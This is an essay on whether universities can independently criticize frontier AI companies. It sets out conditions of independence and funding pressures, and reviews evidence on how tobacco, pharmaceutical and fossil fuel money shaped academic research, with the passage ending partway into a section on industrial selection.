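# Universities as independent critics of frontier AI companies

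## What would it mean for a university to be an independent critic of an AI company?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. University researchers study these models and often criticize the companies, and legislators and journalists go to professors for an opinion that no company has paid for. Many of the same researchers rely on the companies for grants, computing time for experiments and permission to use the models. Their universities also buy the companies' products. It is unclear how far this dependence changes what academics study and say.

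Outside criticism matters because the companies hold most of the evidence about their own products. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, found that industry now makes over 90% of notable models and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. United Nations University's summary of the survey lists releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those with missing details. According to Fudan University's commentary on the survey, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Without these details, outsiders have trouble checking whether a company's account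 of its own model is accurate.

Four leaders of the Stanford institute argued in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that universities can put openness and reproducibility first because they do not exist mainly to reward shareholders or ship products. They contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review for its papers. Chesterman and Loy's *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from "academic authority", the standing that lets universities produce and judge knowledge independently of political or commercial power. This authority rests on shared practices such as peer review and open methods, and they think it weakens as universities find proprietary models harder to question or reproduce. All six writers help to run a university or part of one,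 so they have a stake in the conclusion. Universities can also come under pressure from companies, even without shareholders of their own.

### Three conditions of independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give a usable definition of independence with three separate conditions, all of them necessary. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the model's developer or whoever supplies the resources for testing it. They must also have the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep testing over time.

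A team can be free to design its own evaluation without being able to count on repeating it. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, led the design of Uhura, a benchmark, or fixed set of questions, for testing language models in African languages. But it could access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through the companies' commercial services, OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors had affiliations with a model provider. Adan and colleagues could not establish any terms for renewing the credits. Running the benchmark again on the next year's models would have required either new money or a company's goodwill.

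Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a government body, is in nearly the opposite position. It has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. In a 2025 international testing exercise, its staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and the institutes in charge of the exercise ran them. By contrast, researchers at two Johannesburg universities controlled the design, data and publication of SAfriSenti, a project on South African languages. They used their institution's hardware and some rented computing, and took no outside funding, but they relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited the project's scale.

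So independence comes in degrees, and nobody should expect complete independence. Adan and colleagues say that few academic evaluations would document every minimum condition in the closest existing standard for outside testing.

Criticism also includes work that doesn't involve testing models. Researchers at Qhala, in Kenya, published a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, using only public documents. A lawyer who objects to a company's contracts, or a historian who studies its lobbying, needs little more than a library and a secure job. The practical conditions become a constraint when the critic wants to show what a model does. Qhala's researchers could say what was wrong with the benchmark, but they could not carry out the alternatives they proposed without resources that other people controlled.

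### Which part of the university is the critic?

The *Kalven Report*, the best-known American statement on the subject, says that criticism is the work of individual professors and students, and that the university should be their "home and sponsor" rather than a critic itself. A University of Chicago committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven wrote it in 1967. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, quotes the committee's reason that a university cannot adopt a collective position without inhibiting the members who disagree. By this reasoning, a university that never comments on OpenAI may be doing its job well, as long as its professors can speak.

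That condition is hard to meet because the university has power over the people it sponsors. It hires and promotes them, owns their laboratories and negotiates with the companies they write about.

An individual academic depends on a salary, promotion, grants to pay students, and the good opinion of colleagues who may have company ties. A research center, which has its own staff and usually its own topic, often depends on grants and gifts that run out after a few years. Its director may have a secure job but still have to dismiss half the staff if one sponsor leaves. The university as an institution worries about enrollment, government funding, donors and the price of what it buys. A professor with a secure job can therefore work in a center with insecure funding, at a university that is negotiating a campus-wide contract with the company the professor criticizes. Evidence about one of these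 levels may not apply to the others.

### How universities earn their money, and what tenure covers

Universities draw on four main kinds of income, in proportions that vary widely. Students pay tuition, which mostly supports teaching. Government agencies award grants for particular research projects, usually after other scientists review the proposals. Individuals, foundations and companies make gifts, often for a purpose they name. Under a contract, the payer buys specified work and can bargain over who owns the results and when they are published.

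Research money in particular comes from many sources. *Henry H. Wortis & others v. Trustees of Tufts College*, a 2024 case before the highest court of Massachusetts, lists federal and state agencies, drug and other biomedical companies, family foundations and individual donors as outside funders of research at Tufts University's medical school. Their grants pay a project's direct costs, including part of the lead scientist's salary, and indirect costs such as laboratory space, so the end of a grant affects more than the project it funded.

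A professor who turns down company money may depend on public money instead, which brings its own pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2.2 billion of Harvard's research funding. A federal judge ruled that September that the freeze violated the university's First Amendment rights and ordered the government to restore the money, as reported in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules*. The White House promised to appeal. It denied any retaliation and claimed wide discretion to cancel contracts for policy reasons, according to GBH's *Judge reverses Trump administration's cuts of billions of dollars to Harvard* (2025).

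Tenure is the main protection for an individual. Under the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges, teachers have full freedom in research and in publishing the results, and may speak as citizens without being disciplined by their university. Once they have completed a probationary period of no more than seven years, the university should dismiss them only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency, and should hear their side first. The statement has legal force where a university writes it into its contracts, as Tufts did almost word for word, but it is not itself a law.

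Universities can revoke tenure, as Harvard did in 2025 with Francesca Gino, a business-school professor, after allegations of data fabrication that she denies. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reported that a judge had upheld the university's power to do so under a rule on "grave misconduct or neglect of duty". Even when tenure does protect a professor, it may do so only after she has been dismissed. San José State University dismissed Sang Hea Kil, a tenured professor of justice studies, in November 2025 over her part in pro-Palestinian protests, although a faculty committee had declined to punish her. An arbitrator ordered her reinstatement the following June, nearly seven months later, as Reichman (2026) recounts in *A Big Win for Academic Freedom*.

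Tenure protects a professor's post much better than the means of doing research. Tufts required its tenured medical scientists to raise half of their salary from outside sources. Those who fell short could lose up to 10% of their base salary a year, and the university could gradually reduce their positions to half-time. When professors sued, the court found nothing in the tenure documents that guaranteed the laboratory space they claimed, but it sent the question of pay back for more evidence. In April 2026 The Tufts Daily reported that a state court had ordered Tufts to pay nearly $4 million for breaching the contracts. Computer science departments have their own pay rules, so the numbers may not transfer, but the distinction between the post and the means of research still applies, because an AI researcher needs machines and students much as a biologist needs a laboratory.

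Tenure is a promise from a university, so it does not stop an AI company from declining to renew a critic's grant, letting their computing credits lapse or closing their account. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and most research staff do much of the experimental work but do not have tenure. The AAUP statement gives teachers on probation the same academic freedom as the rest of the faculty, but their university can still let the appointment expire.

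### What dependence could change

A research agenda is the choice of questions and methods a field works on. Candor is the willingness to state and publish findings that a funder, supplier or employer would dislike. A researcher can be independent in one and not the other. For example, a professor may report everything she finds but drift, over ten years, toward questions that companies like to fund, while a colleague may choose an unwelcome question and then soften the answer.

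Lost candor and a shifted agenda are also detected differently. Lost candor can be traced in particular findings that somebody delayed, toned down or dropped. A shifted agenda is visible only across a whole field, in the questions that few people take up, because the individual papers are still honest. Adan and colleagues draw here on the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued in 2021 that dependence on industry's infrastructure puts implicit pressure on researchers to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

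The pressure could reach academics through five channels:

- Money: company grants, gifts, fellowships and consulting fees, which can decide which projects exist and perhaps how their authors word the results.
- Careers: internships, part-time posts and later jobs. A student who hopes to work at a company has a reason not to annoy it, and so does the professor who wants to place that student.
- Compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models. Companies sell it, and give some of it away as research credits that expire.
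- Model access: permission to use a model that only its developer can run, sometimes on closer terms than the public gets. The developer sets the conditions and can end the arrangement.
- The university's own finances, including budget cuts and campus contracts for AI products. These bear on administrators first, and on professors through them.

### What would count as evidence

A tie through any of these channels is a reason for closer scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that anyone has distorted a result. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or advancement, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as valid research. By this definition, a scientist can have a conflict of interest whether or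 not it influences their judgment.

Researchers still often take offense, and ask others to look at their record or to judge the work, not the funding. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely discover motives and that a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and experts who can may do so only after it has caused harm. The committee also cited research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing. These points support rules that apply in advance, such as disclosing or limiting ties. They are not evidence about any one paper, and a reader who rejects a study merely because Google paid for it has not found out whether it is wrong.

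The most direct evidence of lost independence would be documents, such as a contract that lets a company veto publication or messages in which a funder asks for a change and gets it. Comparisons between funded and unfunded researchers are weaker evidence but can cover more cases. If funded researchers keep reaching answers more favorable to the company on the same question, the funding may be the cause, although the company may simply have picked people who already agreed with it. Following the same researchers before and after they receive funding, alongside similar researchers who never receive any, helps to separate the two explanations. For model access, the warning sign would be that researchers lose their accounts after publishing critical papers while friendlier researchers keep theirs. Academics' own reports of topics they avoided are also useful evidence, though memory and grievance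 can distort them.

If funded academics publish results that damage the company and keep their funding, that weakens the claim that funding makes academics less candid. The claim that companies bought a change in research topics would be weaker if academics with no company ties had changed topics just as much, since a field can take up an exciting technology without being paid to. An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence of independence, because when researchers avoid a question for fear of trouble, there is no paper for a company to object to and no refusal to record.

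## What did tobacco, drug and energy money do to research?

Tobacco, drug and fossil fuel companies paid for university research long before AI companies did, and other researchers have spent decades looking for the effects. Critics of AI companies often cite this record, especially on tobacco. The record covers several different effects, since company money can change which topics people study, what results they get, what conclusions they draw from them, or only the tone of their writing. The evidence also varies a lot by industry. Tobacco has the best documents, medicine has thousands of comparable trials, and energy has a few studies, the best known of which is still disputed.

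### Tobacco

On January 4, 1954, the main American cigarette makers ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It disputed recent studies linking smoking to lung cancer and promised money for research on tobacco and health through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had convinced the companies' chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the plan was to create controversy among scientists by amplifying those who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research. The committee hired its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, from the sugar industry, where he had been the first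 scientific director of the industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The cigarette makers may therefore have drawn on existing methods.

Much of the research the council funded was respectable. A board of outside scientists chose most of the grants, which went to researchers at universities and hospitals, often for basic work on how cancer and heart disease develop. Tobacco lawyers picked a separate set of "special projects", partly to find scientists who could testify for the companies. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the ordinary grantees in 1989, and more than 90% of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. But relatively few of the grants tested whether cigarettes caused disease, and the companies could point to the whole program as a sign that they were still looking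 for an answer.

The council was less generous when research it funded produced evidence against cigarettes. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger, who ran a laboratory in Massachusetts, exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the council and found cancers of the larynx. He later testified that the council's representatives pressed him to avoid the word "cancer" in his paper and warned that he would get no more money if he used it. He softened the wording, but his funding from the council still ended.

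For forty years outsiders could guess at the companies' motives but prove little. Then, in May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received about 4,000 pages of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's internal documents, and lawsuits forced the industry to hand over millions more. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on these documents to 1995 and describes it as the point when people working on tobacco control stopped thinking of the companies as partners. The companies' 1998 settlement with American states dissolved the council and two sister organizations. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, barred the companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

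One of those sister organizations was the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette companies set up in 1988, when the argument had moved to secondhand smoke. It funded some studies of passive smoking and many studies of other things that might harm people's lungs. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* reports, from internal papers, that Philip Morris had used existing research to argue that damp homes, infections caught at daycare, heredity and gas cooking could explain children's respiratory symptoms. The center then funded similar projects on asthma and allergies, and a 1997 draft gave reasons for doing so, including the rise of asthma in inner cities. Any one of these projects might have been worth doing, since damp is bad for the lungs, but together they gave the companies a growing literature on causes of asthma other than smoke.

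The center also funded the 16 Cities Study, whose conclusions the companies influenced. The study, led by Roger Jenkins of the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that people breathed less secondhand smoke at work than at home. From 1996 the industry used this finding to argue that workplace smoking bans were unnecessary. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) examined company papers and court and regulatory records, and concluded that the industry had wanted the study in order to get this finding. They also reanalyzed the data. Jenkins had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which lowered the average exposure. When they separated the two, the same measurements implied that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for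 most others. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) noted that Jenkins's reply did not dispute this or their finding that R.J. Reynolds had originated the study and kept substantial control of it. This is the critics' account of the exchange, but anyone can check their reanalysis.

Some of the documents show cruder arrangements. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes reports from 1983 and 1986 that the company wrote but that went out under the names of a trade association and J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor. The reports did not disclose his ties to the industry. A Philip Morris memo contains a request for $6,000 to pay him for a report that would "discuss and refute" claims that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. In 1989, Boddewyn wrote that he was biased because he had been a paid expert witness for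 the industry.

Documents like these cover particular people. The classic study of the wider pattern is by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who asked in 1998 why review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review and helped to code whether it found passive smoking harmful, without knowing who wrote it or what the study's hypotheses were. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews (13%) by other authors.

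After Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, only author affiliation still predicted the conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were about 88 times higher for authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, although with so few reviews the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477.

Barnes and Bero had to establish authors' affiliations themselves because the authors did not always mention them. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (1993), M. R. Law complained that a new book by P. N. Lee, which argued that passive smoking was harmless, did not reveal that Lee was a consultant to the industry. Law also noted that Lee had been making this argument for many years. The consultancy may have shaped Lee's view, or the industry may have hired him because he already held it, and the same uncertainty applies to most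 of the authors in Barnes and Bero's sample. Findings on newer products also differ by funding. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco funding.

Tobacco money therefore changed which topics researchers studied and what they concluded. The evidence that the money caused these changes is about as strong as this sort of evidence gets, because the companies' own documents record the decisions. There is less evidence that it changed researchers' measurements. Critics of the 16 Cities Study could reach the opposite conclusion from its data only because the data were usable. The council's grants also did not turn most of its grantees into defenders of smoking.

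### Drugs

Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, so the research they sponsor often addresses the question that matters to patients. Most trial reports also name their funders, and trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to pool. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that analysts can therefore compare the outcomes of trials with and without company funding, much as they would compare patients with and without a treatment. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

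In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies comparing company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Their review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report favorable results on whether the product worked, a risk ratio with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If half of the other trials had favorable results, for example, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

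This gap is consistent but not enormous; the equivalent ratio for Barnes and Bero's passive-smoking reviews is about 7. The evidence on side effects is less clear than it used to be. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarizes an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, which drew on 48 papers and found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. By 2017 the estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

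More recent work also links company money to findings that a product works. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that mixed industry money with other sources. Heavily cited trials are an unusual group, and every trial in that comparison had some company money. Personal payments seem to matter too. Ahn and colleagues found that randomized trials were more likely to have positive outcomes when the lead investigators had financial ties to a company, as cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of AI research on human language.

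Lundh and colleagues concluded that differences in trial quality, as graded by reviewers' standard criteria, could not account for the gap between company-sponsored trials and others. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others at assigning treatments by chance, keeping staff from foreseeing the next patient's group, and limiting dropouts. They did better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

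These checks can miss bias because they test whether a trial answered its question properly, and a company can bias a trial by its choice of question. It can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival, or with the rival at too low a dose, and then run the trial flawlessly. It can also leave an unwelcome trial unpublished, so reviewers cannot assess it. Authors can also overstate their results. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

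Quality scores can also miss the effect of industry funding in reviews of other people's studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight. The usual grading hardly separated the two groups, giving a high risk of bias to three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry and 20 of the 23 without industry funding. Yet three of the four sponsored reviews had favorable results, compared with one of the other 23. With only four sponsored reviews, the comparison illustrates the problem but can't give a reliable size for the effect.

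Some of the gap no doubt has a more innocent explanation, which is that companies mostly pay for late trials of drugs that already look promising. But that can't explain what Stephan Heres and colleagues found in 2006, when they examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the sponsor's own drug came out ahead. Depending on who was paying, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine and quetiapine beat olanzapine, even though they could not all have been the best drug.

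### A thyroid drug and a university's lawyers

Companies can also try to stop a researcher from publishing. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, the leading brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, paid Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at UCSF, to compare it with three competing versions. Her trial, finished in 1990, showed that the products were bioequivalent (the body absorbed the hormone from them to the same extent) and that most patients could use them interchangeably. The result was unfavorable to Synthroid, which cost more than its rivals. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, delayed publication for seven years, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts.

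Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, described the case in a 1997 editorial, "Thyroid Storm". Boots attacked the study's methods and complained to Dong's superiors. UCSF investigated, found only minor problems and initially backed her. The journal accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 1995. But Dong had signed a contract that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent, and Boots threatened to sue. The university's lawyers told her and her colleagues that it would not help defend them, and she withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear. Meanwhile, a Boots employee published an analysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's paper came out in April 1997, after The Wall Street Journal reported the suppression and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pressured the company.

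UCSF treated Brown & Williamson differently. In the same year, 1995, the tobacco company sued to recover the papers that Glantz had received. The university fought the case, won, and put the documents online that summer. One likely reason for the difference is that nobody at UCSF had promised Brown & Williamson anything, whereas Dong had signed a contract giving her sponsor a veto before she collected any data, and the university had let her do so.

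The scientific question is still partly open. *Thyroid Hormone Replacement in Patients Following Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* reports that professional societies have kept criticizing how the FDA tests bioequivalence, and that the American Thyroid Association recommends against switching between products. Many doctors still prefer the brand-name versions, according to *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine*. So Boots may have had a reasonable scientific objection. It could have published that objection in 1990, and other specialists could have judged it with access to Dong's data.

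In drug research, the evidence shows that industry money changed trial results and, by a slightly wider margin, the conclusions drawn from them. The case that sponsorship caused the difference is good for sponsored trials as a group, because better drugs and worse methods do not explain all of it, but weak for any single trial. Comparisons like Lundh's reveal much less about how funding affected the choice of topics, because they pool only trials that were run and would miss a disease that no company wanted to study.

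### Energy

Oil and gas companies help fund energy research centers at many universities. Lawmakers use these centers' policy reports, most of which are not peer reviewed. A report on the future of natural gas has no outcome that can be scored like a drug trial's, so *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) measured the reports' tone.

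Researchers gathered 1,706 reports, with more than a million sentences, that 26 centers in the United States, Britain and Canada published between 2009 and 2020. They scored each sentence from −1 to +1 with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words listed in its dictionary. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, MIT's Energy Initiative and Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy had received especially large donations from the oil and gas industry. In these three centers' reports, sentences that mentioned natural gas were more positive than sentences that mentioned renewable energy, and about as positive as those of the American Gas Association, which promotes the fuel. In the other centers' reports, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas. The three centers also wrote more positively about companies that funded them.

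Funding was hard to trace. Only 23% of the three centers' reports named their funders, and Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research* noted that some of the 23 comparison centers might have undisclosed fossil fuel money. If so, the comparison would tend to understate any effect. A spokesperson for MIT's center told Gizmodo that funders had no power to approve, reject or oversee its findings.

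The strongest reply came from Columbia, where Almond teaches in the school that houses the criticized center. Jason Bordoff, who works at the center, and the economist Geoffrey Heal examined the 1,556 sentences from its reports that mentioned natural gas. Their *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) showed that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, whatever the mood is about. The program gave a very positive 0.735 to their test sentence, "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About a third of the 1,556 items were actually scraps of tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT for the sentiment toward natural gas itself, it rated 24% of the items positive and most of the rest neutral, while VADER had rated 68% positive.

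Their second objection was that the comparison centers mostly study climate and sustainability, while Columbia's also covers markets and geopolitics. A report on Russian pipelines will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions. They also accused Almond, Du and Papp of playing down awkward results. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal pointed out that the centers with less fossil fuel money were more favorable toward oil than the three heavily funded ones, even though most of the donor companies earn far more from oil than from gas. The less dependent centers also wrote more positively about gas than about wind. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025), on the Columbia center's website, Bordoff and Heal link to a September 2025 paper that again finds no support for the claim of influence, and state that donations are general gifts that the center can spend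 as it chooses.

The objection about VADER means that nobody should rely on the claim that these centers sound like the gas lobby. But the February 2025 response ran ChatGPT only on Columbia's sentences. Showing that the gap between centers was an illusion would require running the same test on MIT, Stanford and the other 23, because a crude measure that misreads every center's reports in the same way would not by itself create a gap. The second objection matters most here, because different layouts and subjects could create one. But a center's choice of subjects may itself depend on its funding. If gas companies prefer to fund work on pipelines and markets, a center that takes their money may switch to those topics, and its tone may change as a result. A center that already worked on pipelines would also attract gas companies. Almond, Du and Papp had no data on when the money arrived, so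 they could not separate these possibilities and did not claim to show causation.

In *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024) reviewed all the work they could find on the subject in English, which came to 14 academic publications and 21 reports by campaigners, students and faculty. Several of these studies looked at which topics researchers work on. The anthropologist Bret Gustafson counted 82 publications from industry-sponsored energy centers at Rice and Oxford. Of these, 74 dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five with renewable energy. The political scientist Laurie Adkin examined federally funded researchers in energy and environmental science at two universities in Alberta, Canada's main oil province. She found that 52% worked on fossil fuels and 15% on renewables, biofuels and efficiency combined.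 The funding was public, and Adkin argues that the industry shaped the government's priorities, though a province that depends on oil might have chosen the same priorities without industry influence.

Two of the cases that Hiltner and colleagues describe concern the conclusions of research, and the evidence in them is more direct. In one, TransAlta, a Canadian coal company, funded research by Warren Kindzierski, a public health professor at the University of Alberta, who reported, contrary to earlier research, that coal plants did not harm local residents' health. Emails released under a freedom of information law showed that the company had helped assign, review and publicize the work, and that Kindzierski had asked it for comments on his drafts. TransAlta then used the research to lobby against a coal phase-out.

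In the other case, Exxon paid a Harvard law professor to write about why punitive damages, which courts impose to punish especially harmful conduct, were inappropriate. At the time, Exxon was appealing a $5 billion award of such damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The legal scholar Shireen Barday found that corporate-funded law review articles argued against punitive damages, while those with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended them. Courts at all levels later cited the Exxon-funded articles. Exxon's lawyers also cited them, without mentioning the funding.

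Hiltner and colleagues acknowledge that causal evidence of bias in fossil-funded university research is limited, but they are not neutral observers. One co-author, Jennie Stephens, said in Maynooth University's *New study reveals fossil fuel industry's deep ties to universities* that she had worried since 2003 about the industry using universities to slow the move away from fossil fuels. Another, Emily Eaton, needed more than three years and a court case to get her university in Saskatchewan to release basic information about its fossil fuel contracts.

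Newer work has mostly counted the money or studied how people talk about it. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* reports that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities take money from fossil fuel companies. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) compared 50 news articles with 39 policy documents from 32 British and American institutions and found a wide gap between the public debate and the universities' own rules. It did not test whether the money biases research. It cites a figure of more than $700 million from Exxon alone to American university research partnerships since 2010, while Hiltner and colleagues cite a count of at least $770 million to American universities from six companies and their allies between 2010 and 2020. These totals are hard to reconcile, although they cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of payment. Researchers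 will find it hard to measure the money's effects if they cannot establish how much universities received.

The energy evidence suggests that industry-funded research differs in its topics and perhaps its tone, but the evidence that the funding caused either difference is weak. There are a few well-documented cases of funding changing conclusions, but no large comparison like those for drug research.

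### In defense of sponsored research

Research that favors its funder is often right. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of their Covid vaccine favored the vaccine, and the vaccine worked. A high rate of favorable trials is partly a good sign, because it can mean that companies drop their failures early. Companies also pay for expensive trials that public funders would struggle to afford. Even *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a critical review of spinal implants, calls industry partnerships important for medical technology, though it also calls for more independent research and cites a study in which about 85% of industry-funded orthopedic trials reported favorable results.

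Industry sponsorship does not always inflate the effects a study reports. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments on statins, the cholesterol drugs, and found larger effects in those without company money. A company deciding whether to fund expensive human trials wants to know if the drug works, whereas an academic may need a striking result to get published. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favor of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could just about explain the difference.

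Some researchers with industry ties also argue that their critics apply the rules selectively. In 2003 James Enstrom, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a study, partly funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, that found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from tobacco-related disease. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he insisted that his critics attacked him because they disliked his results. He noted that Jonathan Samet, a prominent critic, had testified against the tobacco companies in court and did not declare this in later work on secondhand smoke. That is a fair point about disclosure, but it doesn't strengthen Enstrom's finding, because the case against secondhand smoke rests on many studies by many people and would be much the same without Samet's work.

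The defense is strongest against the claim that company money makes a study bad. It is weaker against what happened in medicine, where the studies passed the usual tests but together gave too favorable a picture. It also does little to address a case like Dong's, where the sponsored work was sound and the sponsor objected to it.

### How anyone found out

In tobacco and medicine, critics could check research against what happened to people's health. Epidemiologists could count deaths from smoking whatever research the companies funded, and drug trials showed whether patients got better. Comparable evidence on natural gas took longer to arrive. A 2011 MIT report, which had industry funding, called gas a bridge to a low-carbon future, and Hiltner and colleagues fault it for ignoring research on methane leaks. Anyone who doubted the report at the time had far less evidence than critics have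 now. Almond, Du and Papp note that satellite measurements have since improved estimates of leakage and made gas look much worse for the climate.

Comparison also requires many studies of nearly the same question, paid for by different funders. Medicine has thousands of trials that share a format and name their funder. Barnes and Bero needed only 106 reviews because the split was so lopsided, but a gap as small as the one Lundh and colleagues measured would not have shown up in a sample that small. Energy reports differ in subject, length and purpose, so Almond, Du and Papp had to compare the tone of sentences instead, and Bordoff and Heal could argue that the study compared unlike things.

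It took internal documents to show what funders meant to do, because harm statistics and comparisons of studies can't reveal intent. Nearly all of those documents came out through leaks, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. A 1978 manual for industries facing regulation, which Hiltner and colleagues quote, recommended discreetly hiring leading academics as consultants or giving them grants, because "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". If the method works as intended, asking the experts whether the money affected them will not reveal much.

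UCSF's library of industry documents holds about 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe a new tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, for searching this and similar collections. They warn that company papers can also mislead, because people who expect a lawsuit write memos knowing a court may read them. The archive is extensive for industries that courts have forced to release documents, especially tobacco, but the equivalent papers for most other dealings between companies and universities are still in private files.

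## How can funding mislead a field when no researcher is dishonest?

Some people in the tobacco and drug cases behaved badly, but misconduct doesn't explain the general pattern in medicine well. Company-sponsored trials do about as well as others on standard quality checks, yet they favor the sponsor more often. Philosophers of science have described several ways company money can mislead a field even if every researcher reports their findings honestly. The best developed is industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes, without asking them to change anything. Holman and Bruner (2017) explained it in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using a disaster in heart medicine and a computer simulation.

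### The heart drugs

A heart attack often leaves a patient with extra, badly timed heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm disturbance. By the late 1970s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and many cardiologists reasoned that this would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could themselves threaten survival and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, counted extra heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Their count was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

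Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Researchers whose views remained favorable to the industry kept their funding and published prolifically. They wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without company money were also judging the drugs by counting heartbeats.

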